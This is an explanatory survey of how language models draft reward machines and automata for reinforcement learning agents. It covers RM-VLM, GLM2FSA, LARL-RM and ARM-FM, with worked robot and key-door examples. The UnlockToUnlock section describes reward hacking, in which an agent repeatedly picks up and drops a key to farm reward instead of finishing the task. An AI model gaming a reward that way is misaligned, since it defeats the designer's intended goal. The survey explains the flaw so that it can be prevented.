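# Language models drafting reward machines from task descriptions, and what human comparisons can add

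## Reward machines, propositions and comparisons of trajectories

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that determines when a learning agent receives reward. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total over time. A programmer has to write the reward function that produces these numbers, which is hard to do well for tasks with several stages. A reward machine splits such a task into a few states, for example "no coffee yet" and "carrying the coffee", with rules for moving between them and a reward on each move.

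Language models can now draft a reward machine from a sentence. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses one model to write both the machine and the list of events it reacts to, and a second model to recognise those events in images. An older approach infers the machine from a person's answers to questions about trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that an agent produces. The person may only have to say which of two trajectories is better. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that an algorithm can recover the correct machine from such comparisons, provided someone can also point out errors in the machines it proposes.

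People have limited patience for questions of either kind. Their comparisons can be used to build a reward machine from scratch, or to check and repair one that a language model has drafted. Which use is better depends on what a machine contains and how much of it a comparison can reveal.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an office grid where an agent has to fetch coffee and then go to the office. An agent that steps into the office cell receives a reward of 1 if it visited the coffee machine earlier and 0 if it did not. Its position is the same in both cases, so no function of position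 alone can give the correct reward.

A reward machine keeps only the part of the agent's history that is relevant to the task. The agent could instead take its entire history as input, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With four possible moves per step, there are about a trillion different sequences of twenty moves, and nearly everything in them is irrelevant to whether the agent has coffee.

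### The formal definition

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set P of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current moment such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A labelling function L takes one step of experience (state s, action a, next state s′) and returns the set of propositions that are true at that step. The sequence of these sets over a whole trajectory is its trace. A simple reward machine is then a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

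- U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the one it starts in, and F is a set of terminal states that end the episode;
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ is the reward function, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

(2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. There is also a more general version, in which each machine state emits a whole reward function instead of a number.)

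Each time the agent acts, the labelling function produces a set of true propositions σ = L(s, a, s′), the machine moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives δᵣ(u, σ). The reward still depends on history if one looks only at the environment. It stops depending on history once the agent keeps track of the pair ⟨s, u⟩, because u already carries whatever the machine needs to remember. The pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, with transition probabilities

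p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Any standard algorithm can therefore learn a policy π(a | s, u), a rule for choosing action a based on the environment state s and the machine state u.

The agent can see the reward machine, so it can also exploit the machine's structure. In a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent computes after every step what the reward and the next machine state would have been from every other machine state, and it trains on those imagined experiences too. An agent that enters the office without coffee therefore still learns how to get to the office, which it will need to do later. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning, which stores one value estimate for every combination of state and action, still converges to an optimal policy with this addition.

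A reward machine has finite memory, so it can distinguish histories only by properties that a regular expression can describe. For example, it can check whether an agent has visited a room three times, but it cannot keep an unlimited count of visits.

### A robot that must not recharge while wet

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task that several later papers reuse. A robot moves on a grid of coloured tiles. It must never touch lava, it must reach a recharge tile, and if it steps in water it must visit a dryer tile before it recharges. The propositions are lava, water, dryer and recharge. Each tile has one colour, so at most one proposition is true at a time, and none is true on a blank tile. The traces below omit steps on blank tiles, because the machines stay in the same state there.

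The rules about lava and recharging need a machine with three states: *en route*, where it starts, and *success* and *failure*, which are terminal. A recharge tile sends the machine to success with reward 1, a lava tile sends it to failure with reward 0, and anything else leaves it en route with reward 0.

Now add the drying rule. The lava-and-recharge machine is in the same state before and after the robot steps in water, so it must treat the next recharge tile identically in both cases. But the correct rewards differ: a dry robot should earn 1 and a wet one nothing. Any correct machine therefore needs separate states for dry and wet. Nor can the wet state be the failure state, since a wet robot can still dry off and succeed. The drying machine has four states, with these moves out of the two that are not terminal:

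| Current state | lava | water | dryer | recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | failure, 0 | wet, 0 | dry, 0 | success, 1 |
| wet | failure, 0 | wet, 0 | dry, 0 | failure, 0 |

On the trace [water, recharge], the lava-and-recharge machine stays en route and then moves to success, giving rewards of 0 and 1. The drying machine goes to wet and then to failure, giving rewards of 0 and 0. On [water, dryer, recharge], both machines end in success and give rewards of 0, 0 and 1. So [water, recharge] is a distinguishing trace for this pair, while [water, dryer, recharge] can't show which machine the user wants.

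*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) puts the task on an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes the robot downward with probability 1/32 at each step. The drying machine has four states, so there are 64 × 4 = 256 pairs of grid cell and machine state, far fewer than the number of possible histories. In the paper's motivating example, the wind blows the robot into water and the robot detours to a dryer tile. The detour looks pointless to anyone who knows only about lava and recharging. If the detour path is labelled a success and the direct path a failure, the lava-and-recharge automaton no longer fits these labels.

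The English version of the drying rule doesn't specify whether a wet recharge ruins the episode, as in the table, or merely doesn't count, so that the robot can dry off and try again. It also doesn't specify whether the robot can dry off without a dryer. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), which uses a version of this grid, a wet robot can dry off by visiting a drying carpet or by staying on empty tiles for k steps in a row, and may then charge. The automaton for lava and drying under that reading has 12 states and 34 edges. A language model that drafts a machine from the English sentence has to use one interpretation, and the user may never notice which.

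### The same rules as a temporal-logic formula

Many systems draft a formula instead of an automaton. The usual language is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. It adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X α means that α holds at the next step, F α that α holds eventually, G α that α holds at every step from now on, and α U β that β holds at some point and α holds at every step until then. The robot's rules become

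G ¬lava ∧ F recharge ∧ G (water → ((¬recharge U dryer) ∨ G ¬recharge)).

The last part means that whenever the robot touches water, it either does not recharge until it reaches a dryer or does not recharge again at all. A person or a model could easily leave out "∨ G ¬recharge", but the shorter formula requires the robot to visit a dryer after every contact with water. It therefore rejects [recharge, water], where the robot recharges properly and touches water afterwards. If every episode stops at the first recharge tile, the two formulas agree on every trace that can occur.

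Software can compile any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. *LTL and Beyond* (2019) describes how to turn this DFA into a reward machine by attaching a reward to reaching its accepting states. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the DFA for the robot's rules is small. Separate automata for lava, recharging and drying need two, two and three states, which makes twelve combinations. Merging all the combinations in which the robot has broken a rule leaves five states. That is one more than in the table, because the formula also covers robots that keep moving after they recharge, and the DFA has to track whether those robots are wet.

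In *LTL and Beyond*, the agent receives the reward at every step where its trace so far satisfies the formula. The robot's formula stays true after a correct recharge, so a robot that charged and then sat still would receive a reward of 1 at each later step. The paper's coffee formula has an extra clause to prevent such repeated rewards. Ending the episode at the first recharge also works.

DFAs can express somewhat more than LTLf. For example, a two-state DFA can express the rule that the robot must touch water an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can.

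### Questions a person can answer

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied several kinds of question a learning algorithm can ask a teacher, two of which matter for reward machines. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether one trace is acceptable, for example whether the robot may go through water and then recharge. In an equivalence query, it shows the teacher a complete machine and asks whether the machine is correct. If it is not, the teacher replies with a counterexample, a trace on which the machine is wrong.

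Comparisons, or preference queries, came into automata learning later. The learner shows two trajectories or traces and asks which is better, or whether they are equally good. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, also allow the answer that the two are incomparable. They use comparisons because earlier studies found that people mislabel them less often than membership queries, though each answer carries less information. In the robot example, if a user rates [lava] and [water, recharge] as equally good, the learner knows that the two traces should get the same label, but not whether both are fine or both are failures. If the user prefers [recharge] to [water, dryer, recharge], that may only be because the shorter route is quicker.

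Most of this work builds on L\*, the algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a DFA from membership and equivalence queries. L\* fills in a table with beginnings of traces as rows and endings as columns. Each cell records whether the beginning plus the ending is acceptable, and beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. Before it proposes a machine, L\* makes further membership queries until the table is closed (adding one more event to a beginning always gives a row that the table already has) and consistent (beginnings with identical rows still have identical rows after the same next event). It then makes an equivalence query, adds any counterexample and all its prefixes to the table, and repeats. For the robot, its first proposal has two states, one for "charged" and one for everything else, and wrongly accepts [water, recharge]. Suppose the teacher returns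 that trace as the counterexample. The empty trace and [water] have identical rows so far, but adding "recharge" makes only the first acceptable. L\* therefore adds "recharge" as a column, which makes the two rows differ and gives the machine a separate wet state.

L\* needs polynomially many membership queries in the size of the problem, and linearly many equivalence queries. Equivalence queries are hard to answer, because few people can look at an automaton and find its mistake. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) describes two common substitutes. One is to check the proposed machine on randomly sampled traces. The other is to find several small machines that fit all the answers so far and ask about a trace on which they disagree.

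### Four things to specify

A complete specification consists of the propositions, the labelling function, the transition structure and the reward values. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right.

If the propositions for the robot's task leave out water, a trajectory that crosses water to reach the recharge tile has the same trace, [recharge], as one that avoids water. Every reward machine over those propositions therefore gives both trajectories the same reward.

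The labelling function fails in a different way, since it has to determine from sensor readings or images whether a proposition holds. Parać and colleagues treat it as a set of imperfect sensors and apply Bayes' rule to each reading. Suppose the robot is on water in 5% of its steps, and its water detector fires in 90% of those steps and 10% of the others. When the detector fires, the chance that the robot is on water is about 32%. Each false alarm puts the drying reward machine into its wet state until the robot visits a dryer, and a robot that correctly recharges in the meantime gets no reward.

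The drying machine and the lava-and-recharge machine differ in their transition structure, which automata-learning algorithms were built to find. These algorithms usually take the propositions as given. Hsiung and colleagues, for example, assume that the learner and teacher both know the machine's possible inputs and outputs before the first question. A language model that drafts a machine from a sentence often has to invent the propositions as well as the transitions.

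Reward values matter even when the automaton is perfect. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues give an example with ordinary Markovian rewards on tile types, learned from demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava. The rewards led to good behaviour on the original map, but when one recharge tile was removed, the route with the highest total reward ran through lava. A machine that ends the episode at lava prevents that failure, because no reward can follow. Its reward values can still lead the robot to take reckless risks. Suppose a shortcut saves one step but passes directly above a lava tile, where the wind blows the robot into the lava with probability 1/32 and has no other effect. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ for some γ below 1. The shortcut is then worth (31/32)γⁿ and the safe route γⁿ⁺¹, so the robot prefers the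 shortcut whenever γ is below about 0.97. At γ = 0.9, changing the reward for touching lava from 0 to −3 makes the robot take the safe route, without any change to the machine's states or transitions.

### Differences that never show

Several different machines can also encode the same reward function, as Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Such machines agree on every trace that the environment can produce but may differ on traces that it cannot. With four propositions there are 16 possible sets of true propositions, but only five occur on the robot's grid: the empty set and the four single colours. A full definition of the drying machine must still specify the next state for each of the other eleven sets, such as the one for a tile that is both water and recharge. The machine has two non-terminal states,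 so there are 22 free choices, each among four destinations. This gives roughly 18 trillion transition functions that no robot on this grid could tell apart.

Trace-equivalence, which requires the same rewards on every possible trace, is therefore a stricter test than agreement in the environment. In experiments by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, many runs recovered exactly the intended DFA, while others produced variants that were nearly indistinguishable from it given the demonstration and the grid. Someone who compares trajectories from a simulator cannot correct a mistake that no simulated trajectory can reveal. An algorithm that makes up its own traces can reach such mistakes, but it may ask about a tile that is both water and a charger, which the person cannot sensibly answer. Some of these hidden differences will never affect the robot, but others matter if the map changes.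 For example, the lava-and-recharge machine and the drying machine always give the same rewards on a grid without water, but not on a grid with water.

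## LARL-RM: a drafted automaton corrected by the agent's own rewards

The first automata generated by language models contained no rewards. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLM2FSA, an algorithm that turns a short task description such as "cross the road" into a finite automaton that specifies what an agent should do. Two years later, LARL-RM used a similar automaton to help an agent learn a reward machine.

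### From written steps to an automaton

GLM2FSA prompts a language model for the steps of a task and gets back a numbered list. The experiments used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. For the task of crossing at a traffic light, the model listed four steps: locate the light, wait for it to turn green, look both ways, and cross if no cars are coming. Further prompts can break any step into substeps.

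The next stage is ordinary grammatical parsing. A software library called spaCy picks out each verb together with its noun, such as "cross road". GLM2FSA treats these verb phrases as actions unless a keyword marks them as conditions. It creates one state per step, plus a final state in which nothing more happens, and connects the states by fixed rules:

- A step without keywords leads unconditionally to the next state, and the agent performs the step's action on the way.
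- A step that mentions another step's number, such as "proceed to [1]", leads to that step's state.
- "If" creates two transitions. When the condition holds, the agent acts and moves on. Otherwise it does nothing and stays in the same state.
- "Wait" and "after" hold the agent in its state until the condition is true, and then it acts and moves on.
- "Until" makes the agent repeat an action in the same state and move on once the condition is true.

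Any mistake in the text ends up in the automaton. The fourth step above doesn't mention the light, so an agent could wait for green, pause for passing cars, and then cross on red. Yang and colleagues found this error with a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a system for one that violates a formula. The user has to supply the formula and a small model of how the street responds to the agent's actions. Here the formula required the agent to reach its goal eventually, as long as the light kept returning to green with no car coming. The first automaton failed because the agent never approached the crossing, and the second because of the red-light error. The user revised the prompt after each failure, and the third automaton passed. In a later version under the same title, Yang, Neary and Topcu (2025) applied the method to autonomous driving and found that this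 refinement raised the probability of meeting the specifications by 40 percent.

### Why a list of steps is not a task

GLM2FSA's automaton describes one way of acting, but a reward machine has to score every trajectory, including those where the agent acts differently.

For the robot that must not recharge while wet, a language model might write "go around the water, then go to the charger". A robot that follows this plan stays dry, so it never needs a dryer. If the wind blew the robot into the water and it dried off before recharging, it would still have done everything the user wanted, but a machine that rewarded only the plan would give it no reward. A plan for crossing a road also can't show whether the task was just to cross or to cross legally. To check that, the user of GLM2FSA had to write the task separately as a formula.

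### A learner that accepts advice

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) present LARL-RM in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*. The method uses the drafted automaton only as advice for an algorithm that infers the reward machine from the rewards the agent receives. This algorithm has two predecessors.

The first is JIRP, a method by Xu and colleagues. The agent receives rewards from the environment without knowing the rule behind them, so it keeps a hypothesis, its current guess at the reward machine. After each episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the hypothesis predicts for the same trace. If they differ, it stores the trace and its rewards as a counterexample. It then looks for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards on all stored traces, and this becomes the new hypothesis.

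Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the stored traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. JIRP can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula for n states is satisfiable exactly when some machine with n states fits the traces. The search starts at n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a solution.

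The process ends because the learner always chooses the smallest machine that fits the stored traces. The true machine fits every trace, so the chosen machine never has more states than the true one. With a fixed set of rewards, there are only finitely many machines within that size limit. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, so the learner eventually runs out of wrong machines.

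*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) added human advice to this loop. Its algorithm, AdvisoRL, takes the advice as DFAs. A DFA D is compatible with a reward machine A if D accepts every trace for which A gives a positive reward on the last step. D may also accept traces that don't end in a positive reward, but any trace it rejects must end with a reward of zero or less.

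The SAT formula enforces this with two kinds of variable. One, y(p, p′), is true if some trace takes the hypothesis to state p and D to state p′. The other, o(p, ℓ, r), is true if the hypothesis gives reward r when it reads the set of propositions ℓ in state p. For every ℓ that moves D from p′ to a non-accepting state, the formula includes the constraint

y(p, p′) → ¬⋁ᵣ﹥₀ o(p, ℓ, r),

which forbids a positive reward at that point.

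Advice is compatible if every trace that earns a reward satisfies it, even if some unrewarded traces satisfy it too. Suppose the advice for the robot is "reach a charger without touching lava", with no mention of drying. Every rewarded trace satisfies this advice, so the learner keeps it. The learner has to discover the drying rule by itself, when the robot recharges wet and receives no reward. Advice to avoid water altogether is incompatible, because the true machine rewards [water, dryer, recharge]. The learner discards that advice once the robot has earned a reward this way.

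Good advice sped up learning considerably in experiments. On an office grid where the agent had to visit locations b, d, b and g in that order, AdvisoRL needed a median of 454,500 training steps over 30 runs without advice. It needed 307,500 steps when the advice was only to visit b at some point, and 142,500 when the advice gave the full sequence. The median time spent inferring machines fell from 149 seconds without advice to half a second with the full sequence.

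In a taxi task from the same paper, the advice supplied something that the rewards could not. The taxi had to carry a passenger from A to B, and one proposition was true only when the taxi stood at B with the passenger there. A two-state machine that waits for this proposition predicts every reward correctly, so no counterexample ever appears. But it doesn't track whether the taxi has picked up the passenger, which the agent needed to know, so the agent never reached the optimal reward. Given advice to visit A after the passenger had left it, the learner added the missing state and the agent then succeeded, even though the two machines give the same rewards on every trace that can occur.

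### Prompting, drafting and redrafting

LARL-RM replaces the human adviser with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The first prompt describes the model as an expert in American traffic rules and requests step-by-step instructions for turning right at an intersection. In response to a second prompt, the model maps its steps onto a given list of propositions and actions, and in response to a third, it lists the states and transitions. The algorithm assembles the answers into a DFA with a starting state followed by one state per instruction, the last of which is accepting. In a variant for more complicated tasks, the prompt contains example DFAs with descriptions. The model also supplies the propositions in this variant, but someone still has to provide a labelling function that can detect them.

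Learning then proceeds in episodes:

1. The agent acts for one episode, guided by a hypothesis machine that is compatible with the draft, and records the trace and its rewards.
2. If the hypothesis predicts different rewards, the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample.
3. If a stored trace earned a positive reward but the draft rejects it, the algorithm adds the trace to the prompt and asks the language model for a new DFA. A fixed budget limits the number of these requests.
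4. After any new counterexample, the SAT solver finds the smallest machine that fits all stored traces and is compatible with the draft. The agent then starts its value estimates afresh.

If the budget runs out and the draft is still wrong, the algorithm ignores the draft and learns from rewards alone.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that LARL-RM converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without limit. Episodes must be allowed to last at least

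max{2|M|(|A| + 1)n, |M|(|A| + 1)²}

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states, |A| the number of states in the true reward machine, and n the number of states in the largest draft. For the robot on its 64-cell grid, with a four-state true machine and a four-state draft, this comes to 2,560 steps, although 14 moves are enough to cross the grid from corner to corner. The bound in Xu and colleagues' earlier proof, 2^(|M|+1)(|A| + 1) − 1, would be about 1.8 × 10²⁰ steps for the same robot.

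The proof assumes nothing about the language model's drafts, so the guarantee holds even if they are adversarial or random. The guarantee comes from the rewards, and the drafts can only affect how quickly the agent learns.

The proof also needs the propositions and the labelling function to be right. Without a proposition for water, the robot's trace [recharge] sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, and no reward machine can fit both. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes how, when the labels are wrong, the SAT search may build larger and larger machines in search of one that doesn't exist. Noisy rewards cause a similar problem, because a reward of 0.98 counts as a contradiction when the hypothesis predicts 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) handles this case with machines whose rewards are random.

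The inference must also be exact for the guarantee to hold. Xu and colleagues lost their guarantee when they replaced the SAT solver with a faster method that merges states, although their agents still usually reached optimal policies.

Finally, the agent has to try every trace that the environment allows, up to the required length. The learned machine then agrees with the true one on all traces that can occur. The robot therefore has to touch lava and recharge while wet, perhaps many times, which is harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real robot.

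### Two traffic experiments

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested LARL-RM on a simulated car that can move in four directions or stay in place. The propositions record whether the car is at intersection J or b, whether the light is green, and whether another car or a pedestrian is in the way.

In the first case study, the car has to go to J and then to b. GPT-3.5-Turbo's draft covered only the first half, requiring the car to be at J at some point with a green light and nobody in the way. The draft is incomplete but compatible, like the robot's advice that doesn't mention drying, so the learner could keep it and learn the second half from the rewards.

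In the second, the car may take any route to b. The model's first draft was incompatible because it required the car to pass through J, when the car could earn the reward without going there. After a counterexample, the model produced a draft that required only reaching b with a green light and a clear road.

The paper reports 30% faster convergence, but the evidence is thin. It tests two small tasks with five runs each, and it shows learning curves but no table of results to support the 30% figure. The only baseline is the same learner without a draft. A comparison with DFAs written by a person, or with random ones, would have shown how much the language model's knowledge contributed. The paper also doesn't measure how often GPT-3.5-Turbo's first draft was compatible, and that model is now far behind the best ones.

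In a comparison reported in the supplementary material, the researchers switched off the redrafting. A compatible draft still sped up learning, but an incompatible one could make it slower than having no draft. With redrafting on, the agent learned faster than the baseline even when the first draft was incompatible.

### Where the corrections come from

LARL-RM can correct a draft because the environment already gives the right rewards. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) makes the environment's role explicit by using its rewards to answer the membership and equivalence queries of L\*. In LARL-RM's traffic experiments, the researchers had specified the true reward machine themselves, so the language model was helping the agent rediscover a machine they already knew.

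This can still be useful, for example when a game reports a score without revealing its rules and a drafted automaton could help an agent work them out sooner. But many people would turn to a language model because they have no reward function yet. Later systems use the drafted machine to reward the agent. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a second model criticises the drafts, while the method of Parac, Ardon and colleagues can train agents on trajectories that came with no rewards.

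If a user wants the robot to dry off before recharging but has not recorded this anywhere, there is no true reward signal to correct the draft. If the draft leaves out drying, the rewards computed from it will match it on every trace, so the error will remain until a person notices it, perhaps when comparing two trajectories.

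## ARM-FM: a reward machine written and reviewed by language models

LARL-RM uses a drafted automaton only as advice, which the environment's rewards can override. In *ARM-FM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the agent receives the drafted machine's reward at every step, added to the environment's own. The environments in the experiments give a reward only for completing the whole task, which an agent that starts out acting at random may never do. The machine adds smaller rewards for progress along the way.

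### An automaton, its code and its instructions

The name stands for "Automated Reward Machines via Foundation Models". Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which drafted the machines for the main experiments. The model receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment, and it writes three things:

- a reward machine in plain text, with its states, transitions and non-zero rewards;
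- a Python function for each event in the machine, which returns true or false;
- a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

The Python functions together form the labelling function. In DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square, the function `has_key` checks whether the agent is carrying a key. Another function searches every cell of the grid for an open door. The prompt lists the simulator variables that the code may use.

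Code like this avoids the false alarms of an imperfect water detector, because it reads the facts directly from the simulator. But it depends on the environment's source code, as Parac, Ardon and colleagues point out. A physical robot has no variable that records what it is holding, so someone would have to supply cameras and a program to interpret the images.

The instructions let the agent reuse what it has learned in other tasks. An ordinary policy for a reward machine, π(a | s, u), takes the machine state u as an input, but a state's name has no meaning outside its own machine. State u₂ might stand for "open the door" in one machine and "find the ball" in another. ARM-FM replaces u with an embedding of the state's instruction, a list of numbers computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An agent that has learned to pick up a blue key in one task therefore receives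 almost the same input when a new machine includes that subtask. It also receives a similar input for "pick up a red key", which may help it learn that subtask faster.

### What the critic can catch

A second model, the critic, reviews each draft against a checklist. It looks for unnecessary states, missing events, setbacks that carry no penalty, steps in the wrong order, and rewards the agent could exploit. It then either states that no changes are needed or lists the changes required. The first model revises the draft, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. The Python code goes through the same process with another pair of prompts. For DoorKey, a person checked the machine after three rounds and found it correct.

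The prompts give the critic only the draft and the task description, with no test runs. The critic can detect that a draft contradicts the description, but it has no other evidence of what the user wants. If the sentence about the wet robot doesn't specify whether a wet recharge ends the episode, both models may interpret it the same way without pointing out the ambiguity.

Some plainer errors also remained. The machine for Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, should reward the agent for collecting wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order. The version in the paper declares four states but uses five, and it attaches all four rewards to the initial state, where three of them match no transition. As written, the machine gives 0.25 for wood and nothing for anything else. But the agent learned the whole sequence in the experiment, so the software probably used a different version or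 matched rewards to events and ignored the states. The paper records no human intervention on this machine.

### The UnlockToUnlock machine

In UnlockToUnlock, a yellow key opens a yellow door, behind which lies a red key that opens a red door to the goal room. The drafted machine starts in u₀ and has these transitions, with any other event leaving the state unchanged:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
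|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | holds yellow key | u₁ | 0.1 |
| u₁ | yellow door is open | u₂ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | does not hold yellow key | u₀ | −0.1 |
| u₂ | holds red key | u₃ | 0.1 |
| u₃ | red door is open | u₄ | 0.2 |
| u₃ | does not hold red key | u₂ | −0.1 |
| u₄ | is in goal room | u₅ | 0.3 |
| u₄ | holds ball | u₅ | 1 |

The penalties for dropping a key keep the agent from earning reward by repeatedly picking it up. If the machine returned to u₀ without a penalty when the agent dropped the yellow key, the agent could pick it up and drop it forever, earning 0.1 every two steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and no time limit, that would be worth about 5, far more than finishing the task. The machine correctly stops penalising the loss of the yellow key once the yellow door is open, since the agent can carry only one object and has to put that key down to pick up the red one.

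The last two rows contain a mistake. An agent that walks into the goal room moves the machine to u₅ and earns 0.3. No transition leads out of u₅, so picking up the ball afterwards earns nothing from the machine. The agent could earn the reward of 1 only if it picked up the ball before the agent counted as being in the room. A typical successful run therefore earns 0.6 for the keys and doors and 0.3 for the room, a total of 0.9 from the machine.

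The labelling code is also weak because it assumes a particular map. To decide whether the agent is in the goal room, it checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, which a comment in the code describes as an "example check". It also fixes the colours of the keys and doors. On a map with the goal room on the right, or with a blue key, the same automaton would give the wrong rewards, even though its transitions would still describe the task in outline.

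Neither problem stopped the agent from learning, because the environment separately rewarded it for completing the task. The agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and then its success rate on the task rose sharply.

### Experiments in four environments

Each experiment used a different standard learning algorithm and compared an agent that had the drafted machine with agents that didn't. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds.

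| Environment | Algorithm and training steps | Comparison agents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (grid worlds with keys and doors) | DQN, 10 million | plain DQN; DQN with a curiosity bonus; a language model choosing the actions; rewards from an image-text model |
| Craftium (3D resource gathering) | PPO, 10 million | plain PPO |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | SAC, 15 million | SAC with a reward only for success |
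| XLand-MiniGrid (grid worlds with varying rules) | Rainbow, 5 million | Rainbow without machine rewards, instructions or both |

On MiniGrid, the agent with a reward machine beat the others on DoorKey at every grid size, whether the map stayed the same or changed each episode. On three harder tasks, including UnlockToUnlock, it came close to the maximum reward while the comparison agents made no progress. The image-text model, CLIP, scored how closely each picture matched a sentence describing the goal, but the agent learned nothing from these scores on any task tested. The researchers suspect that CLIP handles spatial relations poorly, as well as images as abstract as MiniGrid's.

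In Craftium, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. It consistently completed this sequence with the reward machine but barely got started without it. In Meta-World, with the benchmark's usual detailed rewards removed, the reward machine raised success rates on most tasks, but placing a puck on a shelf required careful tuning of the learning algorithm before the agent succeeded often. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations improved results on most tasks.

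The XLand-MiniGrid experiment tested the instructions separately from the rewards. The researchers trained a single agent on one, three, five or ten tasks at once. Without instructions or machine rewards, the agent failed as the number of tasks grew. The instructions alone helped a little at first. The machine rewards alone helped more, but the agent then had no information about which subtask it was on. Only the agent with both kept a high success rate on ten tasks. In another demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks used a newly drafted machine to solve a new task that combined familiar subtasks, without further training.

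These experiments give good evidence that a drafted machine can make a hard task learnable, because success was defined by the environment's own goal and not by the draft. No agent used a human-written machine, so there is little evidence about how the drafts compare with machines written by people. The agent with the machine also had an advantage over most of the others because it received rewards at each stage, computed from the simulator's internal variables. A hand-written reward for picking up the key might have helped DQN just as much. The paper shows its main results as learning curves and gives no table of final scores.

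### One thousand drafts and a model as judge

The researchers compared open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families by having them write the machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, judged whether the results were correct. It rated the larger models considerably higher, with Qwen3-32B among the best. Mistral-Small wrote valid machines more often than correct labelling code.

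The judge wrote none of the drafts, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it belongs to the same family as one of the top-rated drafters, and related models may misread a task in the same way. Studies of models judging ordinary code also suggest caution. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that 37% of wrong approvals came from bugs the judge had missed, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. A missing transition for a dropped key is a similar omission. The judges in that study also underrated correct code written by people. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend systematically to find fault with code when they judge it against its requirements without running tests.

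Because the judge approves some incorrect drafts and rejects some correct ones, the share it approves could be higher or lower than the share that are correct. The ranking of drafters is more reliable than the percentages if the judge makes similar mistakes about each drafter. Even the ranking is uncertain, because *Bias in the Loop* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes such judges as "promising but fragile" and sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt.

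The researchers could have used a stronger test. XLand-MiniGrid defines every goal in a formal language, such as the agent holding a certain object or two objects being on neighbouring tiles. A program could therefore run many trajectories and check whether each drafted machine reaches its final state exactly when the environment's goal is met. Parac, Ardon and colleagues judged their own drafts by a stricter measure, trace-equivalence with a reference machine.

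ARM-FM reports that no person intervened on any of the 1,000 machines. A person looked at the DoorKey draft and found nothing to change, but the judge checked the XLand-MiniGrid drafts, so the lack of human corrections there isn't evidence that the drafts were right.

### Where people had to step in

For the other environments, a person could take the critic's place in any round and write a comment. The model then received the earlier drafts, the earlier criticism and the new comment. DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup and Craftium needed no such help, but three entries in the paper's table of interventions did:

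| Task | Problem with the draft | Human correction | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlockPickup | No transition for dropping the key | Asked for one | Structure |
| KeyCorridor | Too few rewards to learn from | Suggested rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms | Density |
| Meta-World | Agent grasped the object but didn't move it to its destination | Rescaled some of the rewards | Value |

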